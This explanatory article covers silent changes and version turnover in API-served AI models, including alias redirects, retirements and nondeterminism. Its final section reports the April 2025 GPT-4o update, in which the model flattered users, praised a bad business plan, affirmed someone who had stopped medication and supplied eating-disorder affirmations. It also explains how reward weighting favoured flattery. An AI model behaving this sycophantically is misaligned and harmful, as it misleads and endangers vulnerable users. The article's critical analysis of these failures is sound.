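# Silent updates and rapid version turnover in AI models served over an API

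## What can change behind a model's name?

A served model is an AI model that runs on its provider's computers, like the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. People use it through an app or an API (the interface through which other software sends it requests) and never hold a copy. Ordinary software, once installed, stays the same until the next installation, but a customer of a served model has only a name to put in the request, such as claude-opus-5-5, and the provider decides what runs under that name. The provider can replace the model, move it to other machines or rewrite the instructions around it without changing the name.

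*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) warns that users "have no guarantee that the model behind an endpoint remains unchanged". An endpoint is one address and model name to which software sends requests. An earlier paper from the same group, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), explains that such changes matter to developers, who want to avoid regressions (losses of quality or safety caused by a change), to researchers, who need to be able to repeat their experiments, and to regulators, who assess a model at the start and then assume that the API keeps serving the same one.

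### From the message to the reply

Suppose a shop runs a customer-service program on a model served over an API, and a customer asks whether they can return a kettle that blew up after five weeks. The program puts a system prompt, which is a set of instructions from the developer or provider, before the customer's message. This prompt might include the shop's returns policy and a request to be polite. The shop's developer can rewrite it in a minute, and the customer doesn't see the prompt or any changes to it.

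In a consumer app, the provider writes these instructions. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps start every conversation with a system prompt, which Anthropic updates from time to time. For current models, the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions it uses when web search is on, so users can see only part of this layer.

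The program may also set the reasoning effort, which governs how much the model may think before it answers. More thinking generally gives better answers, but they arrive later and cost more. When the user works through a ready-made tool, the tool's maker usually picks the default effort. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that Claude Code, the company's programming tool, chooses a default, sends it to the API with each request, and lets the user override it with a command. Claude Code also controls how much of the model's earlier reasoning is sent back with each new turn. Changing either can alter the answers even when the API and the model stay the same.

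Once the request reaches the provider, automatic safety filters may stop it before any output or cut off a reply that is already under way. Another model, called a fallback, can then answer if the requested one is blocked or unavailable. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* record a trial feature from July 2026 in which a developer can select "default" to use the fallback Anthropic recommends for each category of refusal. This is convenient, but if Anthropic revises a recommendation, the shop's replies could change without any edit to the shop's code.

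Routing, the automatic rule that sends a request to one of several models or servers, applies even when no filter flags the request. ChatGPT's router decides when to send a question to a variant without reasoning steps. The many servers behind a single model name may also have different configurations. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) mentions separate groups of servers for short and very long inputs, with "sticky" routing that tends to send follow-up messages to the server that handled the first one. Two customers using the same model name on the same afternoon can therefore get consistently different results, as some did during a routing fault in August 2025.

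On the server, software turns the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and runs the model on specialised chips. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each needs its own optimisations, and the company says it holds all three to strict standards of equivalence. A new compiler, the program that translates the model's operations into chip instructions, can still change the results slightly, or severely if it has a bug.

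A model is its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. A saved set of weights is called a checkpoint, and a provider may serve several in turn under one name. New checkpoints often come from more post-training, which follows the first large training run and shapes the model's behaviour and personality. Producing a checkpoint takes real work, but swapping it in only requires a deployment. Whoever runs the servers can also quantize the weights, which means storing each number with fewer digits. This saves memory and money but makes the arithmetic less exact. Chauvin and colleagues suspect that some providers do this without announcing it.

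A model produces a probability for every possible next token. Separate code then picks one, adds it to the text and starts the next round. Anthropic changed this step for models already in service when it added a text watermark, a statistical pattern that lets a checker recognise Claude's writing. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, explains that a secret key and the preceding tokens seed the random choice, which then favours certain tokens. This doesn't require changing the weights. Anthropic says the watermark doesn't affect the meaning or the reader's experience. That is plausible for any one reply, but the code now picks tokens for released models by a different procedure.

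| Layer | Who can change it | How quickly | What a user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and post-training | The provider, or the host of a downloadable model | Training takes time; the swap is one deployment | A new version name, if there is one |
| Number format | Whoever runs the servers | One deployment | Usually nothing |
| Serving software and hardware | Whoever runs the servers | One deployment; hardware can differ by request | At most a configuration code in the response |
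| System prompt | The maker of the app or tool, or the developer | One text edit | Developers see their own; app users see part at best |
| Reasoning effort | The developer, the tool's maker, often the user | One setting | The setting, where the tool displays it |
| Routing | The provider or host | Request by request | Often nothing |
| Safety filters and fallback | The provider; developers can choose some fallbacks | Request by request | A refusal is plain; a substitute model may not be |

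### One name in four places

The complaint "Claude got worse this week" is therefore incomplete unless the speaker adds where they used it. In a consumer app, the provider controls every layer in the table. In a vendor's coding tool, the vendor controls the prompt, the default effort and the handling of the conversation, and the tool then calls a model. A developer who calls the provider's own API writes the prompt and chooses the settings, and the provider controls the rest. Anthropic states that its updates to the apps' system prompts do not apply to the API, and it found in spring 2026 that three changes had made Claude Code worse while the API was unaffected.

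Some third-party hosts are cloud businesses that offer a closed model by agreement with its developer, as Amazon does with Claude on its Bedrock service. Changes do not always reach these hosts on the same day as the developer's own platform. When Anthropic corrected the routing fault of 2025, the fix was fully in place on its own platform by 16 September and on Bedrock by 18 September. Anthropic set 10 November 2026 as the date for completing the watermark's rollout to some older models on Bedrock, a week after announcing it for them. The interfaces can also differ. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic lists an older computer-use tool that works on Bedrock but returns an error everywhere else.

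Other hosts run open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. The host picks the number format, the software and the chips, and the model's name doesn't show those choices. These models may therefore be less stable than users might expect from a public file.

### How silent is a silent change?

A change is silent when a model name starts to return something different and users get no notice specific enough to identify what happened. Changes can be more or less silent. The least silent come with a dated notice that names the model and the effect, so developers can act on it. For instance, on 7 October 2026 Anthropic warned that code written for Claude Haiku 4.5 could break on Haiku 5.5, and listed the settings that might now produce errors.

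OpenAI described its 10 February 2026 update of GPT-5.2 Instant more vaguely. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026), the company promised a more measured tone and clearer answers to advice questions, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the update "Not a huge change". It applied to ChatGPT and to the API name gpt-5.2-chat-latest. That name is an alias, which the provider may repoint to a newer snapshot. A snapshot is a name, usually dated, that is meant to stay with one model. From OpenAI's description, developers could tell roughly how the responses had changed, but not whether the change came from new weights or new instructions, or how it would affect a returns desk.

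A provider can also disclose a change where hardly anyone will see it. In the last footnote of its 2025 postmortem, a long engineering post, Anthropic mentions that its corrected code for picking tokens may treat some borderline candidates differently, and that a few users might benefit from adjusting a setting.

Then there is disclosure after the fact. Both of Anthropic's accounts of faults, on its servers in 2025 and in Claude Code in 2026, are frank and detailed, and both appeared weeks after users had begun to complain. For the users of those weeks the changes were silent, whatever the company published later. (One of the Claude Code changes, a lower default effort, was an exception, because a message inside the tool had explained it at the time.)

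Customers can find out little about some changes by asking the provider. Chauvin and colleagues sent hourly one-letter requests to 189 endpoints from 10 providers over more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. The 19 endpoints they tracked at OpenAI showed none, while four at Microsoft's Azure cloud showed two. Nobody confirmed the changes, and the method cannot distinguish a new model from new infrastructure, so the 37 may not all be swapped models. At least one was probably a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens. When the researchers asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

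### Different answers when nothing has changed

All this would be easier to police if an unchanged model always gave the same reply. It does not, mainly because the choice of each token is deliberately random. The model gives every candidate token *i* a score *z<sub>i</sub>*, and a setting called temperature, *T*, determines how far the choice favours high scores:

$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

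If two candidates score 2 and 1, the software picks the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 it always picks the candidate with the highest score, which should make the output repeatable.

Even at temperature 0, the same model often gives different answers to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, reports a test in which an open-weight Qwen model answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and produced 80 different texts. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City", and further differences followed.

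The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. A different batch size can lead the software to add the same numbers in a different order, and when two tokens are nearly tied, the tiny difference in the result determines which one is chosen. So the shop's reply can depend on how many other people are using the server. Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant routines to keep the order fixed, and all 1,000 answers then matched. The rewritten routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

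Hardware adds to the variation because successive requests may go to different chips. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" repeatedly for two weeks and recorded the log probabilities it assigned to candidates for the next token. The values fluctuated around an average throughout.

OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes a "seed", a number that fixes the random choices and makes outputs "(mostly) deterministic", and a system fingerprint, a code in the response that can show developers when OpenAI has altered its configuration. But in OpenAI's own demonstration, *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), five requests with the same seed and fingerprint, at temperature 0, returned four different texts. The fingerprint is also noisy. A developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, reports that four requests to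 gpt-3.5-turbo returned two different fingerprints, and that both also appeared under another model name.

The shop's program sends the kettle question on Monday and gets a reply approving the return. On Friday it sends an identical request and gets a refusal. The model name may be an alias that the provider moved to a new checkpoint on Wednesday. The provider may have kept the same weights but installed new serving software. Or the words "blew up" may have triggered a safety filter on Friday, and a fallback model wrote the answer. The shop can't tell which of these happened from the two replies alone.

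A difference between two replies does not even establish that the model changed. If an unchanged model accepts the return in 80% of its replies, two replies will disagree 32% of the time. If a change cuts the acceptance rate to 70%, a Monday reply from before the change and a Friday reply from after it will disagree 38% of the time. The shop would be turning away 50% more customers, but a developer comparing one reply with another would hardly notice.

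## What does a version name guarantee, and how long does a version last?

The developer for the shop with the kettle can guard against silent updates by pinning a snapshot instead of using an alias. Pinning means writing the full name of one particular version into the program. Developers generally take a date in a name, as in gpt-5-2025-08-07, to mean that the name will stay with one model, and the word "latest" to mean that it will move. This is only a convention, and what the shop gets depends on what the provider has promised.

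### What the providers promise

OpenAI mostly promises notice before it shuts a model down. It calls a model "active" until it announces a retirement, "deprecated" from then until the shutdown date, and "shutdown" once the model "no longer accepts requests through the standard API". Generally available models get at least six months' notice. Image models and specialised variants, such as those for coding, get at least three months. Models with "preview" in the name may get as little as two weeks. These notice periods apply "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline".

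These periods govern how long a name will work, not whether the model behind it stays the same. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, as it stood in August 2026, defined legacy models as those that "no longer receive updates", which suggests that other models may receive them. At least two did that autumn. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that on 25 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the company fixed a bug that had degraded their understanding of images. It kept the names and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. Few customers would object to the fix, but those who had already tested GPT-6 Sol on images now had results for a version they could no longer use.

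The notice periods are not entirely firm either. In August the three-month category covered only specialised variants. By mid-November OpenAI had added image models to it, and it gave gpt-image-2 three months' notice. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI also gave three months' notice that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions would leave the API on 14 January 2027. These models look generally available, and OpenAI lists no safety or compliance reason beside the dates. It may class old snapshots like these differently, but its written policy has no such class.

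The name chat-latest follows the model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's changelog entry of 24 November 2026 warns that "The underlying model snapshot will be regularly updated" and recommends the GPT-6.2 family for production use. OpenAI moved the name to a different model that day, as it had on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October, an average of about seven weeks apart. The company calls chat-latest a snapshot, although it behaves as an alias. In June the alias tracked the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT, but by November it tracked the latest model available to paying subscribers.

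Other names are less clear. The name gpt-5.6 is an alias for gpt-5.6-sol, but nothing in the name shows this. OpenAI announced its GPT-6, 6.1 and 6.2 models in the changelog under names without dates, so a developer cannot tell from the name gpt-6.2-sol alone whether it is a snapshot.

Google's aliases can switch between preview and generally available models. In January 2026 Google pointed gemini-flash-latest at a preview, and in May it moved the alias to a generally available model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. In late 2024 the plain name gemini-1.5-flash was also an alias. When Google moved it to a new version, the permitted range changed for top_k, a setting that limits how many candidate tokens the software may choose from. The new version reduced any value above 40 to 40.

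Google also uses "shut down" loosely. According to *Gemini 弃用*, the Chinese version of Google's deprecations page, nobody can use an endpoint once its model has been shut down. Yet on 9 March 2026 Google announced in its release notes that it had shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview and that the name now pointed to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Its warning eleven days earlier had mentioned only the shutdown, so a developer who relied on it would have expected errors rather than answers from another model.

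Anthropic tells customers the earliest date on which it might retire a model before it has decided when to do so. Customers can consider this date when choosing a model, whereas OpenAI's notice period starts only when the company announces a retirement. TecAdmin (2026), a website for system administrators that collected the providers' dates on 13 November, reports that Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had "not sooner than" dates between late November 2026 and February 2027. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a tentative retirement date of 30 November. The "not sooner than" dates apply to Anthropic's own platform, while Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own schedules for Claude models.

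### The Gemini 2.5 Pro redirect

In spring 2025 Google broke the convention that a dated name keeps referring to the same model, and many developers noticed. On 4 April it released gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25, a paid preview of its strongest model. On 6 May it released a successor, gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06, and began sending requests for the old name to the new model.

Google announced the change on the day of the switch. Near the end of a long launch post, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, product manager Logan Kilpatrick (2025) explained that 03-25 "now points to" the new version, "so no action is required to use the improved model". He said the update was better at coding and made fewer errors when calling other software. The programmer Simon Willison rushed out support for the new name in his own tool before he read the paragraph explaining that this was unnecessary. Willison (2025), in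 *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, objected that a name with a clear date in it could suddenly lead to a new model. People who used the Gemini consumer app had even less information, since nothing in the app indicated the change (9to5Google, 2025).

The longest protest was *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread started by H_Express on Google's developer forum. H_Express accepted that Google's terms let it change or remove previews without notice, but argued that a date in a model's name signals to developers that the name refers to one fixed model, and that only names containing "latest" should be switched to new models. H_Express asked Google either to restore the March model or to commit to not changing which model a dated name refers to.

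Several developers thought this was unreasonable. One replied that preview models had always moved to newer versions without notice because they were experimental, and another asked what people had thought "not for production" meant. They had a point about the terms, but they didn't explain what the date was for. If "03-25" can refer to the 6 May model, the date gives customers no information beyond what "preview" already gave them.

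It also made published comparisons unreliable. Researchers often test previews because they are the newest models available outside the company. According to the thread, the maintainers of Aider, a coding benchmark, had found an error in their cost figures for the March model and could no longer rerun the test. H_Express also cited a public chart of how well models recall long stories, on which the two dated names now had almost the same score, probably because both pointed to the May model.

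Developers reported practical damage as well. One said that requests which used to take 20 seconds now took more than five minutes and sometimes failed. *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering* came from a team whose software turned survivors' accounts of rape into structured reports for police, lawyers or therapists. The team wrote that the new model refused to engage with these accounts even with every safety filter switched off. Techzine's *Google’s new AI model harms victim support* identified the developer as Jack Darcy of Brisbane. These complaints can't show that the new model was worse overall, because they are the developers' own claims and people whose software improved had little reason to join the thread, but they do show that an upgrade that helps programmers can be disastrous for others using the same model name.

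The redirect was less silent than its critics claimed, because each API response included a field with the name of the model that had produced it, and after the switch this field read 05-06. A program could have compared that name with the one it requested and stopped when they differed. But few developers would have thought to write such a check, because a wrong model name normally produces an error. One paying customer who requested 03-25 and got cut-off replies spent hours looking for the fault in their own code before noticing the field.

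Meanwhile, the March model was still running on Vertex AI, Google's platform for business customers. H_Express reported tests there that compared the text, token counts and log probabilities of replies at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. The replies under 03-25 differed from those under 05-06, but this is weak evidence because the same model can give different replies even at temperature 0. The stronger evidence is that the replies under 03-25 matched those from an experimental version of the March model that Google had not redirected. So for a time the same dated name referred to two different models, depending on which Google service a customer used.

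Another product manager replied for Google in a neighbouring thread called *Massive Regression*. The manager wrote that the company had been trying to get models to developers as fast as possible and had learned that it should warn them before making changes. "We commit to give developers early notice if we are switching anything", the manager wrote. The manager also promised clear guidelines on the stability of endpoints, but did not promise that dated names would stay fixed.

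Google did announce the next switch in advance. On 5 June it said that requests for 05-06 would go to the finished model, gemini-2.5-pro, from 26 June. On that day, it redirected 03-25 there too. Some users missed the announcement. In *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a paying customer complained that 05-06 had become less detailed and less accurate and now wrote like the production model. A reply confirmed that it was the production model. Google later scheduled the old names for shutdown on 2 December 2025. Under that schedule, the Gemini API accepted the name 03-25 for 242 days but served the model of 25 March under it for only the first 32.

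### An error or a different answer

Suppose the shop pins a snapshot, forgets about it, and the provider retires the model. At OpenAI, the request fails. Google Cloud warns that a request for a retired model typically returns a 404 ("not found") error. The returns desk stops answering and customers complain. Within hours, the developer finds the retirement notice and changes one line of code.

If the provider redirects the name instead, the returns desk keeps working, which helps a hobbyist who hasn't looked at a website in a year. But the new model may apply the returns policy more strictly and refuse a customer whom the old model would have accepted, without triggering an error. The shop might find out from its monthly figures, or never. In the 03-25 thread one developer wrote, "I would rather have the endpoint be offline", because an outage is obvious immediately, while a change in behaviour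 can take hours to trace.

I think the developer is right about any program that makes decisions nobody reviews. The shop loses a morning to an outage, but the losses from a model's bad decisions keep growing until someone checks them.

 For a program that only drafts text for a person to check, a redirect does much less harm.

Google has since begun redirecting requests for finished models as well as previews. On 8 October 2026 it deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, both generally available, and began routing requests for them to Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Google's release notes contain no earlier warning for either model, although the company may have written to customers directly. Gemini 3.7 Flash was eight weeks old, and its introductory price was meant to last until the end of December.

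The older Gemini 2.5 models had a longer and more confusing end. In spring 2026 their earliest shutdown date was in June. In *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models for gemini-2.5-flash and gemini-2.5-pro*, a developer running both in production asked what would replace them, since the successors on offer were still previews. By May, Google Cloud listed gemini-2.5-pro for retirement no earlier than 16 October. On 18 September Google closed the 2.5 models to new users but said they were not deprecated and "will continue to be served until further notice", which it gave 45 days later.

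Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* reproduces Google's 2 November notice that from 1 December 2026, requests for gemini-2.5-pro would go to gemini-3.8-flash, at the newer model's prices. Requests for gemini-2.5-flash would go to gemini-3.5-flash-lite, according to TecAdmin's calendar. Customers had four weeks to prepare, compared with none in May 2025. But this redirect sends Pro requests to Flash, Google's faster and cheaper line, whereas the May redirect sent them to the next version of Pro. The newer Flash may well be better at most tasks, but a customer who chose Pro for a particular job would have to test that.

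### How quickly versions turn over

The table gives the lifespans of nine versions, counted from release or, for OpenAI and Anthropic, from the date in the name. The end dates come from the providers' lists, except the one for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which TecAdmin took from Anthropic's page. Some of the end dates are scheduled.

| Name | From | Until | Lifespan | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 13 May 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 29 months | Requests fail |
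| o3-2025-04-16 | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 20 months | Requests fail |
| gemini-2.5-pro | 17 June 2025 | 1 December 2026 | 17 months | Redirect to a Flash model |
| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months | Requests fail |
| claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 (tentative) | 14 months | Requests fail |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 19 May 2026 | 8 October 2026 | under 5 months | Redirect |
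| gemini-3-pro-preview | 18 November 2025 | 9 March 2026 | under 4 months | Redirect |
| gemini-3.7-flash | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 8 weeks | Redirect |
| gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 | 4 April 2025 | 6 May 2025 | 32 days | Redirect |

The table includes only models that already have an end date, so any recent model in it must have had a short life, and the figures are not good evidence of a trend. They do show that a model's lifetime depends heavily on its provider and label. A customer who pinned a finished OpenAI snapshot in 2025 could expect it to last well over a year. Google's "generally available" models have lasted anywhere from eight weeks to a year and a half.

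Providers release new models much faster than they retire old ones. Between 3 September and 17 November 2026, OpenAI released seven general-purpose models over its API: GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. GPT-6 Sol was the newest Sol model for a week. From 1 to 24 November, OpenAI also added two image models, a cybersecurity model, an image classifier and a voice model, and again pointed chat-latest to a different model. Google released four generations of Flash, from 3.5 to 3.8, in 106 days.

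Pinning lets customers delay or skip new versions. A customer that pinned GPT-5 in August 2025 could have ignored every later version until the retirement notice of June 2026. But if a team needs a month to test a model, the provider will often have released a newer version by the time the team finishes its report.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Users of consumer apps cannot pin a model version. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Many users objected. Some had built their writing habits around the older model, and others described losing it as losing a friend. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. It permanently retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date.

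OpenAI defended the decision by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That is fair evidence that most people had moved on, but weaker evidence that few cared, because free users could not choose the model and everyone else had to select it from a menu of older versions. At ChatGPT's scale, 0.1% is also a lot of people, a thousand for every million users. Most of those who objected in February accepted the figure but valued the model's warmth and way of talking, and had no reason to expect the same from a more capable successor.

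Developers had more time to switch. OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest, the API alias for the ChatGPT version, on 17 February 2026 after three months' notice. It kept the dated GPT-4o snapshots available for longer, one until October 2026 and two until January 2027. Businesses could therefore still use models called GPT-4o almost a year after OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Those snapshots were not necessarily the model that ChatGPT users missed, since OpenAI had updated the ChatGPT version separately, including the April 2025 update that it had to reverse.

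OpenAI recommended gpt-5.1-chat-latest as the replacement for chatgpt-4o-latest, then shut down the replacement too on 23 July 2026. Developers who followed the recommendation in February had to migrate again five months later.

### Why providers retire models, and what it costs their customers

Keeping an old model available is expensive even when few people use it. Its weights occupy the memory of a group of chips, which cannot serve anything else in the meantime. A busy model spreads this cost over large batches of requests, so each request costs less than it would on a rarely used model. Google gave capacity as its reason for closing the Gemini 2.5 models to new users in September 2026. In the spring of 2025, it had also paused free API access to Gemini 2.5 Pro because of high demand, which removed the last March version on the Gemini API that had not been redirected to another version.

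OpenAI gives broader reasons for retiring models. It retires older models as it launches "safer and more capable" ones, and it has also cited declining usage, reliability and a simpler choice for developers. Safety is a sensible reason in principle, because customers can keep using an old model with weaker safeguards for as long as the provider serves it. But OpenAI's notices for its 2025 and 2026 retirements don't mention a specific danger in any of the models, and most allow months of further use. Cost and the wish for a simpler lineup probably explain more of these retirements than safety does.

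OpenAI advises customers to send representative requests to both models and compare the outputs, speed and cost before switching. The shop would need a collection of past return requests with the right decision for each, and someone to review every case where the models disagree. If it kept its tests in OpenAI's Evals tool, it would have to move those too, since OpenAI scheduled that tool for shutdown on 30 November 2026.

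The recommended replacement may also change while a customer is preparing to switch. When OpenAI announced in June 2026 that GPT-5 would leave the API in December, GPT-5.6 Sol had not yet come out. By early August OpenAI was recommending it as the replacement, and by mid-November it was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol instead. A customer who had finished testing GPT-5.6 Sol in September would have had to decide whether to start again with the newer model.

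Switching to a new model often requires code changes as well. GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature or return log probabilities, and it can call other software only through OpenAI's newer Responses interface. GPT-6.2 changed how that interface handles a developer's top-level instructions. Developers have to update programs that depend on any of these features before testing them with the new models.

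Customers with fine-tuned models are worst off. Fine-tuning means training a provider's model further on a customer's own examples, such as several thousand returns decisions. At OpenAI, a fine-tuned model shuts down with the base model it came from. The customer would normally repeat the training on a successor, but OpenAI is closing self-serve fine-tuning, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers will be unable to start new training jobs. Google shut down its last tunable model on the Gemini API in May 2025. These customers must try to get the same behaviour from a general model with instructions alone.

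A business can avoid most of this by running an open-weight model on its own machines, where no provider can retire it. But it then has to buy or rent the chips, keep the software secure and accept whatever quality the open models offer. For a small business, that probably won't be cheaper than rewriting a prompt once a year.

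## What happened in the GPT-4o update of April 2025?

In April 2025 about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, most of them with the default model, GPT-4o. On 25 April OpenAI finished moving them to a new version under the same name. The new version was sycophantic, so it flattered people and agreed with them when it should have been candid. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and then published an unusually detailed account of how it trains, tests and approves new versions.

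### From rollout to rollback

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of its two explanations. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) adds the order in which users got the old version back.

| Day | Events |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | OpenAI completes the rollout, and Sam Altman announces it on X |
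| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Users complain in public while OpenAI monitors usage and feedback; late on Sunday night it changes the system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users have the old version back, and paying users follow during the day; OpenAI publishes a short explanation |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes the longer explanation |

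OpenAI changed the system prompt first because that took only one edit. Replacing the model took longer because the company wanted to keep the service stable during the switch. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) that the update had consisted of new weights as well as a new system prompt, so OpenAI needed to change both. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued at the time that instructions cannot stop flattery that a model has learned in training. OpenAI said the prompt change had reduced much of the harm, but it still went ahead with the full rollback.

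The version that OpenAI restored had a milder form of the same problem. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that staff called the April version HH and the late-March version before it GG, and that OpenAI went back to GG to keep its gains in maths, science and coding. But when Altman conceded that ChatGPT had become "too sycophant-y and annoying", he blamed "the last couple of" updates, which included GG. He and other OpenAI leaders had already received puzzling emails in March from people who thought ChatGPT was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them.

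### The replies people received

In the best-known reply, which Willison (2025) reproduced, ChatGPT praised a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick" as "genius". According to the title of the original Reddit post, ChatGPT also advised the user to put $30,000 into the business.

Other replies were dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew." Bloomberg reported that case, and DeepLearning.AI retold it in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

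The examples users posted can't show how often the model behaved like this, because people post the worst replies they get and some of these users were testing how far it would go. But OpenAI has confirmed the general pattern, writing that the model had flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Willison told Fortune (2025) that people might make major life decisions based on advice meant only to make them feel good.

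The lasting damage from HH is harder to determine. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't simply be blamed on HH, which was the default for only about four days. ChatGPT continued to reinforce some users' delusions through the spring and summer, after OpenAI had withdrawn HH.

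### Why the training rewarded flattery

OpenAI makes an update like this by giving the model new post-training. The model first learns to imitate good responses written by people or other models. During reinforcement learning, it then writes responses to a prompt, and the training system scores them and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.

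For the April update, OpenAI combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, fresher data and changes to memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

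An invented example shows how a small change in weighting could do this. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. A candid reply scores 0.70 on the main signal and 0.30 on user ratings. A flattering reply scores 0.50 and 0.90. The total reward is

$$R = w_{\text{main}} \times \text{main score} + w_{\text{ratings}} \times \text{ratings score}$$

| Weights (main, ratings) | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
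|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62 | 0.40 + 0.18 = 0.58 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58 | 0.35 + 0.27 = 0.62 |

Training makes candid replies more likely with the first pair of weights and flattering ones more likely with the second, although the main signal still scores the candid reply higher by the same margin. The two replies tie when the ratings have a weight of 0.25. If that weight starts at 0.20 and two separate changes each add 0.03, either change alone leaves the candid reply ahead, but both together put the flattering one ahead. Engineers who tested each change separately would find nothing wrong. OpenAI did not publish its weights, and its real system has more than two signals, so this example only illustrates the mechanism.

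User ratings favour flattery partly because people are rating answers to their own questions. Someone who has described their business plan is a poor judge of a reply that criticises it. Lambert quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answer. Lambert also wonders who presses thumbs-up. People press thumbs-down in frustration, which usually points to a real fault, but a thumbs-up may only mean that the reply was pleasant.

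OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment", and said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. It is unclear how new OpenAI's training on user ratings was. Willison (2025) was surprised that the company appeared to be doing this for the first time, after collecting the ratings for years. But three days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had described teaching its models with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as normal practice. Perhaps OpenAI had used them less directly before.

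The system prompt may have contributed too. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying that the update launched with a system prompt that had "unintended behavior effects". But in its longer explanation, OpenAI mentioned the prompt only as part of the fix, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from the prompt and how much from the model's weights.

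### What the reviews found

HH did well at every stage of review that produced a score. The offline tests, in which OpenAI runs a model on prepared sets of questions, covered maths, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness, and the results "generally looked good". But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec instructed models not to be sycophantic and employees had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. One was feasible, since Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. Steven Adler, in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, draws on his past work at OpenAI to argue that the company should have had such a test, but he also asks what it would have shown. A test needs a pass mark and someone willing to stop a launch when a model misses it.

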